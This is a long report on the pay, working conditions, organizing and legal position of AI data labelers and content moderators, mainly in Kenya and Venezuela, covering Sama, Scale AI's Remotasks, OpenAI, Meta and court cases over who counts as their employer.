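Scale AI ran something close to a trial of better pay in Venezuela, though no law required it. The program, Remotasks Plus, offered invited workers training, a minimum hourly wage and bonuses. In *How do platforms pay data workers?*, Posada, Quijano and Tubaro studied it from March 2020 to April 2021, using interviews with former participants and Remotasks' data on every Venezuelan participant's hours, quality, bonuses and payments.

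The workforce grew steadily during 2020, and the program became the main source of income for many people, though a small group did most of the work. The growth suggests that better terms attracted workers, but the pandemic began at the same time and took away other jobs. The study had no comparison group to separate the two effects.

The terms soon got worse. Workers told MIT Technology Review that the platform undercounted their hours, and a few months into the program it stopped paying for any time beyond 60 hours a week. Scale AI cut bonuses at the start of 2021. Posada and colleagues found its criteria for bonuses and penalties unclear, and they give worsening conditions as one reason participation fell that year. In April, Scale AI closed the program and moved everyone back to the ordinary platform. Many workers said they never received their last payment, but the company said it had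 no record of any outstanding payments.

Workers' earnings are harder to establish. In 2022, a year after the program had ended, a Scale AI executive told MIT Technology Review that Venezuelans averaged a little more than 90 cents an hour. The magazine's reporter opened an account and made 11 cents in two hours, including a tutorial. *Data Work and Platform Extractivism* (Posada, 2026) describes a family of four who worked on Remotasks and another platform, Hive. On their best day, in December 2020, they earned $20 between them. Pay dropped early the next year, and by the summer their Hive earnings were below the $5 a week they needed to withdraw any money.

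Workers accepted these terms because the local alternatives were poor. *Deeply Embedded Wages* (Posada, 2024) cites a 2021 survey that reported unemployment of 51% and a minimum wage below $20 a month. At 90 cents an hour, a worker would earn that monthly wage in about 22 hours. When other jobs pay so little, a platform can cut its rates substantially before most workers leave, as the monopsony model describes.

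Scale AI could lower its costs without leaving Venezuela because nothing obliged it to keep its promises. A legal wage floor could have prevented this, but the company could still have recruited elsewhere. Posada told MIT Technology Review that "platforms can move," and Scale AI was already holding online training camps in Asia and Africa.

Venezuela could have raised workers' incomes more safely by making it cheaper to convert their pay into bolivars. Platforms paid through digital wallets, and workers often lost part of the money to fees when they converted it. Lower fees would increase take-home pay without raising the buyer's costs.

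### Ability and willingness to pay

A raise of $2 an hour for 10,000 full-time workers, at 2,000 hours each, would cost $40 million a year. That is 0.4% of the revenue of a developer that takes in $10 billion a year.

Anthropic's figures allow a rough check against real volumes of work. If each of the 133 million exchanges on its human feedback platforms took five minutes, the total would be about 11 million hours, and a $2 hourly raise would cost around $22 million. Five minutes is a guess, but even at 20 minutes the raise would cost less than $90 million. Skywork's reward models needed at most $70,000 worth of annotations, so doubling the pay would add little to the cost of building them.

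An outsourcing firm could not absorb such a raise so easily and would have to get the money from its buyers. For 3,000 workers, roughly Sama's workforce in Kenya, the raise would cost $12 million a year, which is more than the $8.6 million they would earn in total if they were all paid the company's lowest salary.

Buyers that can afford the raise may still refuse it. In the earlier example, adding $2 brings the host country's cost to $4.00 an hour, compared with $3.30 in the alternative country, including 50 cents for the move. Over 20 million hours, a buyer would save $14 million in the first year by leaving, and more in later years once it had paid for the move.

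The wages of American data workers suggest that buyers pay more for workers they think they can't replace. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* describes a British chatbot trainer who made $11.25 an hour, even counting unpaid training time. In bargaining, a union or ministry in Nairobi would benefit more from knowing which tasks a buyer has failed to place elsewhere than from knowing the buyer's revenue.

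## Case histories of worker pressure and how buyers responded

Between 2022 and 2026, Kenya lost four large sources of data or moderation work amid worker complaints, bad press or lawsuits. None of the companies blamed labor costs. In two of the four cases, the outsourcing firm stopped working for the buyer.

### OpenAI's toxicity labels, 2021 to 2022

In late 2021, OpenAI signed three contracts, worth about $200,000 in total, for Sama to label descriptions of sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*, reconstructed the project for TIME from payslips, internal documents and interviews with four of the workers. About three dozen people, in three teams, read and labeled passages of text so that OpenAI could train a detector for toxic language.

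OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour. Perrigo reported that workers took home $1.32 to $2 of that, while Sama put the range at $1.46 to $3.74. Sama said the rate also covered its premises, benefits, quality checkers and team leaders. Even so, doubling the lowest take-home pay would have added only about 11% to the hourly rate OpenAI paid, ignoring taxes.

Three of the four workers who spoke to Perrigo said that Sama expected them to label 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, while Sama said the number was 70. Passages ranged from about 100 words to well over 1,000. At 250 a shift, a worker has just over two minutes for each, too little to read a long one properly. All four workers said that the job had scarred them mentally and that counseling was rare and unhelpful. Sama replied that its therapists were available at any time, and OpenAI said that pay and mental health care were Sama's responsibility.

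In February 2022, Sama began a separate pilot to collect sexual and violent images for OpenAI. For $787.50, it delivered 1,400 images, including some in a category that OpenAI used for child sexual abuse. Within weeks, Sama canceled all its work for OpenAI, eight months early.

Sama said that OpenAI sent extra instructions mentioning illegal categories after the pilot began, and that Sama's East Africa team objected right away. OpenAI blamed a miscommunication and said that it had never wanted images in those categories and had not opened them. Managers told the four workers, however, that Sama was ending the OpenAI work because of TIME's February 14 exposé of its moderation work for Facebook. Three days after the article, Sama's chief executive, Wendy Gonzalez, told senior colleagues that the company would wind down the OpenAI work.

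The labelers had not asked for this. One worker recalled that when managers said they did not want to expose staff to such material again, the labelers replied that they supported their families with this job. Most moved to other projects, losing a bonus of about $70 a month on a basic salary of $170, and others lost their jobs.

OpenAI lost much less. Sama delivered a last batch of labels in March, and OpenAI put the final value of the contracts at about $150,000, so OpenAI had probably received most of what it ordered. OpenAI confirmed that the labels helped it build a detector that it later added to ChatGPT and remove toxic text from training data. It does not name its suppliers, so another firm may have finished the job. There is no sign that the workers' distress or the cancellation changed OpenAI's definition of toxic text.

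### Facebook moderation at Sama, 2019 to 2023

The moderators TIME had written about organized on a much larger scale. *In Nairobi's Silicon Savanna, African workers are taking on Big Tech* (Hellerstein, 2023) reports that Sama provided most of Facebook's content moderation for Africa. Its staff in Nairobi reviewed violence, sexual abuse and hate speech, some for as little as $1.50 an hour. The Next Web's *Meta cancelled the contract with the people who saw what its glasses see* reports that 81% of 144 moderators who were clinically assessed showed severe or extremely severe symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder.

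In 2019, Daniel Motaung, a South African moderator at Sama, led colleagues in demanding better pay and conditions, and the company dismissed him. TIME centered an exposé on his story, and Columbia Journalism Review credits the article with leading to a lawsuit against Facebook in Kenya and a successful vote to unionize. Former moderators accused Sama and Meta, Facebook's parent company, of subjecting them to conditions that amounted to human trafficking and of interfering with their attempts to unionize. Kenyan courts have let claims against Meta go ahead.

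On January 10, 2023, Sama announced that it would not renew its $3.9 million contract with Facebook, eliminating about 200 jobs in Nairobi. It called the decision strategic. The company was giving up all moderation and language work to concentrate on labeling images and video, and it later said it regretted ever taking on moderation.

Meta gave the Facebook moderation work to Majorel, another outsourcing firm with an office in Nairobi. In 2025, the Guardian and the Bureau of Investigative Journalism found that Majorel, by then owned by the French company Teleperformance, had moderators reviewing Meta's content in Accra, Ghana.

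Sama's retreat from language work probably mattered more for AI training than the lost moderation contract. Sama, Kenya's best-known data employer, had stopped selling the kind of labor that most directly shapes how a chatbot behaves, although by 2026 it was offering to evaluate models. Meta does not appear to have changed its moderation rules because of the dispute.

The dispute continued in 2026, when 30 former moderators sued Meta and Sama for 3.6 billion shillings, or about $28 million, according to Muthoni's *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*. One of the moderators accuses the companies of intimidating staff and dismissing those who would not conform.

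### Remotasks' exit from Kenya, Nigeria and Pakistan, 2024

Remotasks, Scale AI's labor platform, left Kenya with almost no warning. Musau (2024), in *Remotasks users unable to access popular online gig site*, quotes an email that announced Remotasks was "discontinuing operations in your current location effective March 8, 2024" and promised payment for completed work. By the following Tuesday, the website was blocking Kenyan users.

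Jon Gold, who summarized a Rest of World investigation for Computerworld, reported that the platform cut off Nigeria and Pakistan in the same month. Many workers found out only when they tried to log in. A company spokesperson attributed the closures to "enhanced security protocols" and the lack of notice to an administrative error.

The company later gave AFP a different explanation, saying that it had closed workers' accounts for breaking its internal rules, though it acknowledged that it had reduced its presence in Kenya. It also said it had paid for every completed task. Workers disputed this, and the Data Labelers Association was considering legal action.

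The two explanations may describe the same problem. AlgorithmWatch found a WhatsApp group named "Remotask Accounts" during its investigation of the trade in platform accounts. A platform that can't tell who is using its accounts may find it easier to block a whole country than to investigate each person. The block would be a security measure, but it would also cut off everyone there who had followed the rules.

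Any pressure that Remotasks might have been responding to is harder to find. The Data Labelers Association did not launch until early 2025. The think tank Brookings cites an investigation in which Kenyan workers on Remotasks did not know that Scale AI owned it. There had been critical press coverage, and in September 2023 Scale AI complained of "misunderstandings and mischaracterizations" of how it treated workers.

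Kenya's president, William Ruto, had also drawn attention to Remotasks. In January 2024 he met one of its workers, Brian Kipchumba, at a rural polytechnic, and in February he told Kipchumba's story at a summit in Dubai. According to the news site Pulse, some Kenyans feared that the publicity would bring scrutiny and taxes. Remotasks closed in Kenya only weeks later, but Ruto's speeches would not explain why it left Nigeria and Pakistan at the same time.

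*Impact of Remotasks' Closure on Kenyan Workers* (Okinyi, 2024), a collection of interviews by a former Remotasks worker, reports that the platform shut thousands of accounts across African countries. Okinyi treats the closure as discrimination by location. Its effect on data is uncertain because some of the workers may have continued through accounts registered in other countries. Chooi's study of Llama models is the only attempt to trace the effect of such a withdrawal on a model's behavior, and its results were inconclusive.

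### Meta's smart glasses, 2026

In February 2026, Sama workers told two Swedish newspapers, Svenska Dagbladet and Göteborgs-Posten, that video they labeled from Meta's Ray-Ban smart glasses showed people having sex, undressing, using the toilet and handling bank details. One worker, quoted by NDTV, doubted that people in the videos knew, "because if they knew they wouldn't be recording." Meta had sold more than seven million pairs the year before and was using the labels to teach its models to interpret what a wearer sees.

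Less than two months later, Meta ended the contract. Sama announced 1,108 redundancies on April 16, and The Next Web reports that the workers had six days' notice. Most of the jobs existed only to serve Meta, according to the journalist Caleb Sama's *Sama to Lay Off 1,100 Workers in Kenya After Meta Contract Ends* (2026).

Meta said Sama "don't meet our standards" but would not say which standards or when it had assessed Sama. Sama replied that Meta had never told it of any failure. In TechCabal's *Sama to lay off over 1,100 Kenyan workers after Meta contract ends*, Sama's country head, Annepeace Alwala, treated the loss of the contract as normal in an industry where "client programmes evolve". Naftali Wambalo, a co-founder of the Africa Tech Workers Movement, accused Meta of retaliating against workers who spoke out. Meta did not respond to the accusation.

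The workers' disclosures caused Meta more trouble than the layoffs did. Britain's privacy regulator asked Meta for information, Kenya's regulator opened an investigation, and an American law firm sued on behalf of customers, accusing Meta of falsely advertising the glasses as "designed for privacy". The News International's *Meta glasses lawsuit now covers people who never wore them* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs extended the case on August 31 to bystanders who had never owned a pair.

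It is unclear who labels the footage now. If Meta has started to blur faces or remove intimate clips before anyone reviews them, the workers changed the data that its models learn from, but not if it has only hired another contractor to review the same videos.

TIME (2026) reported in November that Sama was liquidating. A few weeks earlier, Vota (2026), in *IFC Checked Sama's Fire Exits. Nobody Checked the Client Exit*, had criticized the lack of attention to what would happen if a client left. The IFC, the World Bank's arm for investing in private companies, had focused on the building's safety. The liquidation also gives workers another reason to sue buyers, because a liquidated employer may have little left to pay them.

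### Why a withdrawal after pressure does not prove its cause

HapaKenya (2026), a Kenyan news site, suggested that the timing of Sama's layoffs pointed to a connection with its and Meta's legal troubles. The suspicion is reasonable, but timing alone doesn't establish it, because buyers also drop suppliers for reasons unrelated to worker complaints. In 2025, Meta invested $14.3 billion in Scale AI, which raised concerns that Meta could learn what its competitors were developing. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI was phasing out its work with Scale and that Google planned to cut ties.

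Suppose p₁ is the chance that a buyer leaves within two months of a scandal, and p₀ is the chance that it would have left in those two months anyway. If scandals never persuade a buyer to stay, the share of these departures that the scandals caused is:

(p₁ − p₀) / p₁

If p₁ is 30% and p₀ is 5%, scandals caused five out of six departures. If p₀ is 20% instead, they caused one in three. Nobody seems to have measured either number for data work, and news reports are a poor guide to them because a scandal that ends in 1,108 layoffs gets more coverage than one after which the buyer stays.

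Meta kept using Sama for moderation after TIME's exposé in February 2022, until Sama gave up that work. In 2026, Meta was buying annotation from Sama while both companies were defendants in court. Meta had stayed through complaints about trauma, pay and the suppression of a union, but it left within two months of disclosures about its customers' private lives.

This comparison makes it more likely that the Swedish reports contributed to Meta's decision, but through embarrassment and pressure from regulators and customers, not through the workers' bargaining power. Meta's explanation and Wambalo's may overlap. Wambalo said Meta was enforcing "standards of secrecy". If Meta's standards did require silence, talking to journalists would have breached them. An assessment of Sama dated before February 2026 would support Meta's explanation, but Meta has not published one.

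Worker pressure was probably not the main reason Remotasks closed in Kenya. The platform had also stopped accepting new workers in Thailand, India, Poland and Vietnam, which a wish to punish Kenyans for complaining would not explain. A general change in fraud control or staffing fits these facts better, though trouble in Kenya may still have influenced the decision to close there completely.

The OpenAI contract is the best-documented case, with records that include a dated message from Sama's chief executive, but it is still uncertain what Sama was reacting to. The illegal images and TIME's exposé came in the same month, so it could have been both.

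If workers in Nairobi believe that 1,108 people lost their jobs because workers talked to journalists, they may be deterred from speaking out, even if Meta had a different motive.

### What worker organizations have demanded and won

Data workers and moderators have formed several organizations, most of them in Kenya. The table lists their main demands and the publicly known results.

| Organization | Main demands | Known results |
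|---|---|---|
| Data Labelers Association, Kenya | Fair pay, mental health care, benefits, collective agreements, looser confidentiality rules | 1,100 members by mid-2026, training for workers, contact with lawmakers |
| African Content Moderators Union | Better pay and conditions for moderators | A vote to unionize in 2023, a map of outsourcing firms in Africa |
| Global Trade Union Alliance of Content Moderators | Fair wages and safe conditions across borders | Links between unions |
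| BPO Industry Employees' Network and Code AI, Philippines | Job protection, free speech at work, a law on AI | A part in discussions of an AI bill |
| Informal networks, Venezuela | Few formal demands | Shared advice and translated instructions |

None of these worker groups appears to have signed an agreement with an AI developer. Computer Weekly reports that the Data Labelers Association, which gained 339 members in its first week, wants collective agreements with the intermediary companies that operate between workers and the large technology firms. A Kenyan union can reach these intermediaries more easily than OpenAI or Meta. The intermediaries could agree to higher pay or longer contracts, but they would need a buyer's consent to change its labeling instructions.

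The association recruits in person as well as online. In February 2026, it held one of its largest events at the Nairobi Arboretum, where Koebler heard a speaker compare today's technology companies with the Imperial British East Africa Company. The association's secretary general, Michael Geoffrey Asia, used to spend eight hours a day annotating pornography and then work a second job as the human behind AI sex chatbots. He developed insomnia and PTSD. Unsurprisingly, mental health care is near the top of the association's demands.

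The African Content Moderators Union grew out of conditions at Sama, according to Mathenge in *Data Workers Organizing*, a documentary by one of the union's organizers. The union's clearest achievement since the vote has been obtaining information about who employs whom. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reports that five members asked employers for the personal data the companies held, to help uncover the supply chain.

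The Philippine groups speak for a much larger industry, with 1.84 million outsourcing workers, but most of their concerns lie outside data work. Outsource Accelerator's *Filipino workers demand AI bill for job protection* describes how the Coalition of Digital Employees – Artificial Intelligence (Code AI) took up the case of Renso Bajala, a call center worker at Concentrix. Bajala told Rest of World that, under AI supervision, he had to take 30 calls by lunchtime, which used to be a full shift's work. Concentrix then fired him, and the coalition demanded his reinstatement. The coalition also fears job losses, since industry estimates suggest that automation could eliminate up to 300,000 jobs within five years. A law that met these demands would regulate employers' use of AI on workers but would not cover the feedback work used to train AI.

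Venezuelan workers have mostly helped one another to keep earning. Cierpe and Tubaro combined a survey with interviews and found three kinds of response, which they call resilience (roughly, coping with the platform), reworking (getting better results out of it) and resistance (openly challenging it). Resistance was less common than the other two. Workers relied on family, neighbors and people they knew only online. These ties are enough for passing on tips but are a weak basis for a strike. Some Venezuelans have also studied their own workplaces for the Data Workers' Inquiry, a project in which 19 workers in six countries researched and reported on their colleagues' conditions.

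India has unions for technology staff, such as the Karnataka State IT/ITeS Employees Union, and others for gig workers, but apparently no organization specifically for data workers. This also weakens Kenyan data workers' bargaining position, because a buyer facing a wage demand in Nairobi can turn to a large Indian workforce with similar pay and no comparable association.

The Kenyans' most durable gains have come in court. Equidem's *Mass layoffs in Kenya raise serious concerns over Meta's evasion* credits them with legal precedents "that matter beyond Kenya", though Equidem campaigns on workers' behalf. Many are still waiting for a remedy. In 2026, more than 100 former workers were seeking accountability for their conditions, according to Nabiswa's *Outsourcing boom faces scrutiny over cost of digital labour*. Ngugi's *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health* (2026)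 reports that in November the Oversight Lab, a human rights group, was still calling for compensation, investigations and tighter regulation of outsourcing.

### Demands about instructions and unsafe models

Any of these demands would be directly relevant to alignment only if it concerned the instructions, the treatment of raters who disagree, or the reporting of dangerous model behavior.

A workshop on AI safety in Nairobi on April 15 and 16, 2026, would have been an obvious place to raise such matters. The Global Center on AI Governance organized it with Careful Industries, a British consultancy, and the Data Labelers Association contributed. It ended the day Sama announced its layoffs. Participants discussed whether AI is made safely, as well as whether it is safe to deploy and use, a definition of safety broad enough to include how a model behaves.

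The center's account of the event is almost entirely about the people who make AI, and it discusses safety in terms of their wellbeing and health. It cites research that found more psychological distress among African moderators than among moderators elsewhere. It mentions no demands about labeling instructions or dangerous outputs. The center planned to publish workers' own descriptions of ideal working conditions, which could include more specific proposals.

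Joan Kinyua wants buyers to discuss a product's purpose with the people labeling its data, which is the closest an organization's leader has come to such a demand. Individual workers have asked such questions on the job. In March 2022, a Sama labeler asked OpenAI's researchers whether a story counted as sexual violence when a character's consent became ambiguous partway through. The document that Perrigo saw contains no reply. A union could ask buyers to answer such questions in writing within a day and send the answer to every team. Without answers, labelers have to guess, and a detector trained on their guesses may treat similar passages inconsistently.

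The workers who labeled video from Meta's glasses had no way to flag clips they thought were filmed without consent, according to The Next Web. They eventually told journalists instead. An internal channel would have given Meta a chance to remove the clips before they became a scandal, and created a record of what the company knew.

In AlgorithmWatch's *How Algorithmic Systems Govern Kenya's Content Moderators*, a former moderator called Vivian says that disagreeing with an automated quality score could affect bonuses, shifts and job security. This makes it safest for workers to choose the label they expect the software to give, even when that label is wrong. Unions could demand that a person review a disputed score before it reduces anyone's pay, and ask the buyer to keep the worker's label on file with the software's. The buyer could still ignore the worker's label in training, but it would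 know that the worker had disagreed.

Only one documented objection in these four episodes stopped a buyer's data collection, and it was to images Sama was collecting for OpenAI. Sama said its East Africa team complained to executives and the company ended the pilot. This was an unusually easy case, because some of the images were illegal under US law. The objection was also about what Sama should collect, not how a model should behave. Sama did not say whether the objectors were ordinary labelers or managers.

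### Obstacles and sources of strength

Confidentiality agreements make it hard for workers to compare notes, which is the first step in organizing. Sama's contracts typically included them, according to The Next Web. Oskarina Fuentes, the Venezuelan platform worker in Colombia, could not name a former employer to AFP because of such an agreement. If workers cannot name the company, they cannot warn others about it, and a union cannot easily find everyone who worked on the same project.

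Buyers have good reasons for some secrecy. Workers who have seen a stranger's bank details or naked body should not be free to describe that person to friends. But an agreement could protect customers' data and unreleased products while leaving workers free to discuss pay, hours, instructions and dangerous model behavior. Among the Data Labelers Association's demands, ending strict confidentiality agreements is the most likely to help alignment, because it could let workers report problems that a buyer has ignored.

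Changing these confidentiality agreements alone would not be enough. Bajala says he broke no confidentiality agreement, and Concentrix accused him of violating its code of discipline and ethics. Code AI describes an industry-wide "code of silence". Managers at Accenture reportedly watch employees' social media for leaks.

Short contracts let an employer get rid of an organizer by not offering her another one, and she then has to show that her complaint was the reason. Members of the Data Labelers Association told Computer Weekly that some contracts last only a few days, and one member said that she lost her job after speaking up for others. Workers are also easy to replace. The association's vice president, Ephantus Kanyugi, says that when people leave in frustration, companies "already have someone in the pipeline".

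Press coverage has been workers' most effective form of pressure so far. It has damaged customers' trust in buyers and brought in regulators, and a few people can use it without a strike fund or a recognized union. But a client with a reputation to protect may respond by dropping the supplier. After TIME's 2022 exposé, zeroG, a subsidiary of the airline group Lufthansa, wanted Sama to remove evidence of their relationship from its website, and Sama did. ZeroG then ended its business with Sama, which protected Lufthansa's name but didn't help anyone at Sama.

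Publicity is more likely to improve conditions when it is expensive for the buyer to leave. At Sama's lowest salary of $238 a month, three months' pay for 1,108 workers would come to about $790,000. Meta might still have left if it had owed them that, since the sum is trivial for a company of its size, but the workers would have had three months to find other jobs instead of six days. Unions could ask for such a payment to be included in the contract between the buyer and the outsourcing firm.

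Scarce skills offer more bargaining power than publicity, but they do not tie the work to one country. Facebook's moderators in Nairobi needed to understand languages from across Africa, yet Meta was still able to have moderation done in Ghana. Workers can also move between countries. Kauna Malgwi, who moderated Facebook posts for Sama, is now in Nigeria. If the people in Nairobi, Accra and Lagos who can judge Hausa or Amharic content all belonged to one organization, a buyer that moved its office between those cities would have to bargain with the same group again. These workers would also be in the best position to negotiate over instructions, because the buyer hires them for judgments it cannot easily check.

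## Labor statutes and court rulings in Kenya, India, the Philippines and Venezuela

No court in Kenya, India, the Philippines or Venezuela appears to have decided, after a full trial, that a foreign buyer employs the people who label its data or moderate its posts. Kenya came closest in 2023, when a judge called Meta the moderators' principal employer in an interim ruling, but the question has not yet gone to trial.

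| Country | Who is the employer? | Does labor law cover self-employed platform workers? | Can workers sue a foreign buyer? | Known enforcement for data workers and moderators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya | The outsourcing firm, and possibly the buyer | Generally no | Yes, but the buyer's liability is undecided | Interim orders in 2023, which an appeal court lifted in 2024 |
| India | Usually the outsourcing firm | For social security only | Untested | None |
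| Philippines | Usually the outsourcing firm | Only if they can show that they are really employees | Possibly, if the buyer does business there | None against foreign platforms |
| Venezuela | By presumption, whoever receives the work | Only if the presumption holds | Untested | None |

### Kenya's lawsuits against Meta

Kenya's Employment Act defines an employer as anyone who enters into a contract of service to employ a person, together with that employer's agents, managers and foremen. Sama signed the Facebook moderators' contracts, so it was clearly their employer. The outcome of the lawsuits depends on whether Meta was also their employer.

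Daniel Motaung sued Meta and Sama in May 2022 over his treatment at Sama, and more than 180 other moderators sued in 2023 over their layoffs. Meta asked the Employment and Labour Relations Court to drop it from both cases. Its lawyer argued that Meta's companies were American and Irish, did not trade in Kenya and were not subject to the Kenyan constitution. She added that Motaung's only contract was with Sama, which had accepted full responsibility as his employer.

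The moderators' lawyer, Mercy Mutemi, replied that Facebook had millions of users in Kenya, earned money from them and paid the country's digital service tax. She cited an Australian ruling that the video game company Valve was doing business in Australia because it had many online customers there. On employment, she relied on a 2005 Kenyan judgment about outsourced workers. She said it established that a company that assigns and supervises work can't escape liability when the work harms someone.

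Two judges kept Meta in the cases in early 2023. Justice Jacob Gakeri held that Motaung should have obtained permission to serve court papers on companies abroad, but gave him a chance to do so instead of dismissing the claim. He did not get that permission until January 2024, according to *Jurisdiction over Meta Inc. in Kenyan Courts* (Nothias, 2026). In the moderators' case, Justice Mathews Nduma Nderi held that it did not matter whether the alleged violations took place in physical or virtual space, as long as they fell within the court's jurisdiction.

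On June 2, 2023, a third judge, Byram Ongaya, went much further and found in *Arendse & 42 others v Meta Platforms, Inc & 3 others* (Kenya Law, 2023) that Meta was the moderators' principal employer, while Sama and Majorel were secondary employers that acted as its agents. One moderator, Mahlet Yilma Lemma, had sworn that Meta controlled the training materials, the software, the standards of work, the number of moderators and their pay. She was supposed to watch the first and last 15 seconds of each video and spend no more than 60 seconds on an average item.

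This finding undermined the case for the layoffs, because Kenyan law lets an employer make people redundant only if it no longer needs their work. Sama could say that it was leaving content moderation, although Ongaya noted that it had also blamed Meta for withholding the business. Meta, however, still needed moderators and was getting them through Majorel. If Meta was the employer, the jobs still existed, so Ongaya blocked the redundancies until the trial.

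Ongaya also applied the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 2007 to work done on a screen. The act puts duties on whoever employs workers or occupies a workplace, and he reasoned that it bound Meta because Meta owned both the work and the digital workspace. He ordered Meta and Sama to provide "proper medical, psychiatric and psychological care" in place of wellness counseling, and barred them from retaliating against the moderators for suing.

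These orders were temporary. To grant them, Ongaya had to be satisfied that the moderators had a good enough case and would otherwise suffer harm that money could not repair, but he did not have to decide the case itself.

### The Court of Appeal's two judgments

On September 20, 2024, the Court of Appeal issued two judgments, and each side won one of them.

In *Meta Platforms, Inc & 2 others v Motaung & 186 others* (2024), published by Kenya Law, three judges dismissed Meta's attempt to get out of the lawsuits. Meta had presented its objection as a question of jurisdiction, which a court can sometimes settle before a trial. The judges replied that Meta was disputing facts rather than the labor court's power to hear employment cases. Those facts included whether Meta did virtual business in Kenya, whether the alleged violations happened there and whether it had employed Motaung.

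Meta had filed no sworn statement to support its version of the facts. The judges held that, even if it had, the facts were too central to the dispute to decide without a full hearing. A Kenyan court can dismiss a claim early only if the claim is plainly hopeless. The lower court had found that these claims were not plainly hopeless, and the judges saw no reason to interfere with that decision.

The judgment therefore lets the moderators try to prove that Meta was their employer. The judges deliberately did not decide whether it was, or whether Meta carries on business in Kenya.

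In the second judgment, *Samasource EPZ Limited t/a Sama v Meta Platforms, Incorporated & 186 others* (Kenya Law, 2024), the same judges lifted Ongaya's orders, as Muthoni (2024) reported in *Loss and win for Meta and moderators*. They objected that the orders stopping the redundancies had no end date, and that Ongaya had intervened in the contracts and ordered psychiatric care before properly hearing the companies.

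The two judgments seem inconsistent, because in the first the judges approved an extension of earlier temporary orders that had also protected the moderators' jobs. The length of the orders may explain the difference, since the earlier ones were to last only until a judge heard the moderators' request for protection, while Ongaya's were to last until the end of a trial that had no date.

The moderators had struggled to enforce the orders even while they were in effect. In August 2023, Meta agreed to confidential mediation, which Kenya's former chief justice Willy Mutunga was due to lead. The parties failed to settle within the 21 days they were given, and Mutemi accused the companies of "buying time". The moderators then asked the court to hold Meta in contempt for failing to pay them. JURIST's *Kenya judge dismisses contempt of court charges against Meta* (2023) reports that Justice Nderi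 refused in December, finding that Meta had used lawful measures throughout the case.

According to Nothias, both cases were still pending in March 2026, nearly four years after Motaung sued. The delay has made Meta's status more important, because Sama is now liquidating.

A win against Meta would not necessarily help people who label data for other companies. Meta supplied the moderators' software and policies, and it has millions of Kenyan users. A developer that emails its instructions to an outsourcing firm and sells nothing in Kenya would be harder to sue. OpenAI falls in between. It gave Sama instructions, and at least one labeler could ask its researchers a question, but Sama's staff supervised the teams.

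*AI and the African Gig Economy*, by CIPIT, a technology law center at Strathmore University in Nairobi, explains that Kenyan data annotators who work as independent contractors have no right to the minimum wage or paid leave. A former worker on the Remotasks platform would first have to prove that an employment relationship existed, whereas Sama's moderators had signed employment contracts.

### Kenya's Business Laws (Amendment) Bill

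Less than two months after the Court of Appeal ruled, the government printer published a Senate bill that would change who answers for outsourced workers. Most of it concerns investment permits, land and counterfeit goods. The text on Mzalendo's *The Business Laws (Amendment) Bill, 2024* (2024), a page run by a Kenyan group that monitors parliament, has three clauses on this kind of work:

- Clause 10 would add people who work "remotely or on-site" in outsourcing or IT-enabled services to the Employment Act's definition of an employee. An employer would still be whoever entered into the contract of service, along with that employer's agents, foremen and managers.
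- Clause 11 would require outsourcing companies to give employees the tools and resources they need. It would also make these companies "responsible for any claim raised by an employee" about the contract of service. They could no longer defend themselves by arguing that somebody else benefited from the work.
- Clause 12 would extend the Occupational Safety and Health Act to the same workers and make a remote location count as a workplace.

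The bill's sponsor, Senate Majority Leader Aaron Cheruiyot, has presented it as a way to attract investment. In a post on X reported by Kenyans.co.ke, he said the trade ministry had gathered the proposals from industry under a program to make Kenya more competitive. In the National Assembly, Majority Leader Kimani Ichung'wah argued that the present law is written for workers with an appointment letter and a physical workplace, which makes it hard for companies to hire remote workers. He said updating it would create more jobs, according to allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026).

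Workers' leaders believe the bill is meant to protect foreign buyers. The Standard reported in December 2024 that the Kenya Union of Gig Workers opposed it as an attempt to stop workers from suing technology companies. In *Kenya*, the journalist Samson Nderi (September 2025) described a court petition by tech workers who attributed the bill to lobbying by those companies and their outsourcing partners after the Meta lawsuits. The timing fits that account, and Cheruiyot says industry asked for the changes, but neither proves that Meta lobbied for them.

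A commercial lawyer raised the opposite concern about Clause 11, telling TechCabal for *Kenya proposes new law to hold outsourcing firms liable for employee claims* that strict liability could deter large outsourcing firms. Both concerns can be right, since the clause would place more responsibility on companies like Sama, which could reduce the legal risk to buyers like Meta.

The three clauses don't expressly bar a lawsuit against a buyer. The definition of an employer would still include agents, so moderators could keep arguing that Sama was only Meta's agent. Claims about forced labor or constitutional rights might also fall outside clause 11, which covers claims about the contract of service. But a buyer's lawyers could argue that by making the outsourcing company responsible for "any claim", parliament meant to make it the only one responsible, and a judge might agree.

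The bill could settle this by adding a sentence stating that clause 11 does not reduce anyone else's liability. Its supporters would lose nothing if they only want to make employers' duties clear. Without that sentence, workers whose outsourcing firm goes bankrupt could have a valid claim but no one to pay it.

The position of platform workers is also unclear. Clause 10 would make someone who works remotely within "an information technology enabled service" an employee, but the bill does not define such a service. A person labeling images at home might qualify. However, an employer would still need to have entered into a contract of service, which platforms usually avoid, so a platform worker could count as an employee while the platform does not count as an employer. In *How a new bill could deny gig workers employee protections* (Kipruto, 2026), Wycliffe Alutalala, chair of the Africa Tech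 Workers Movement, asks lawmakers to use clause 10 to reclassify people hired online as employees.

Kenya's Senate passed the bill in August 2025. In June 2026, the High Court dismissed a petition by 36 digital workers who said the Senate had not consulted the public properly. Justice Bahati Mwamuye ruled that the petition was premature because a bill can't be challenged as a law until it is enacted. In July, the bill was at its second reading in the National Assembly, with debate due to resume on July 28.

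The bill does not appear to have become law since then. Mzalendo's tracker showed no presidential assent in late November 2026, and there seem to be no reports that the National Assembly has passed it. A different bill with the same name, which began in the National Assembly, became law on December 11, 2024, according to a separate Mzalendo page.

### India's labor codes and state laws

India replaced 29 labor laws with four codes on November 21, 2025. They cover wages, industrial relations, social security, and safety and working conditions.

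An outsourcing firm is normally the legal employer of the annotators who work there. India's Code on Wages extends the minimum wage to employees in every industry, where the old law covered only listed occupations, and sets overtime pay at no less than twice the normal rate. The safety code requires letters of appointment and gives most workers one day of paid leave for every 20 days worked, once they have worked 180 days in a year. These rules are directly relevant to conditions like those in Noida, where an annotator told ThePrint that taking three days off in a row meant dismissal.

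In India, a company that uses contract workers in its own establishment must pay their wages if the contractor fails to. This might help people who label data at a client's premises. It probably does not apply to an AI developer in California that buys finished labels from a firm in Karur, because the workers are in the firm's establishment, not the developer's.

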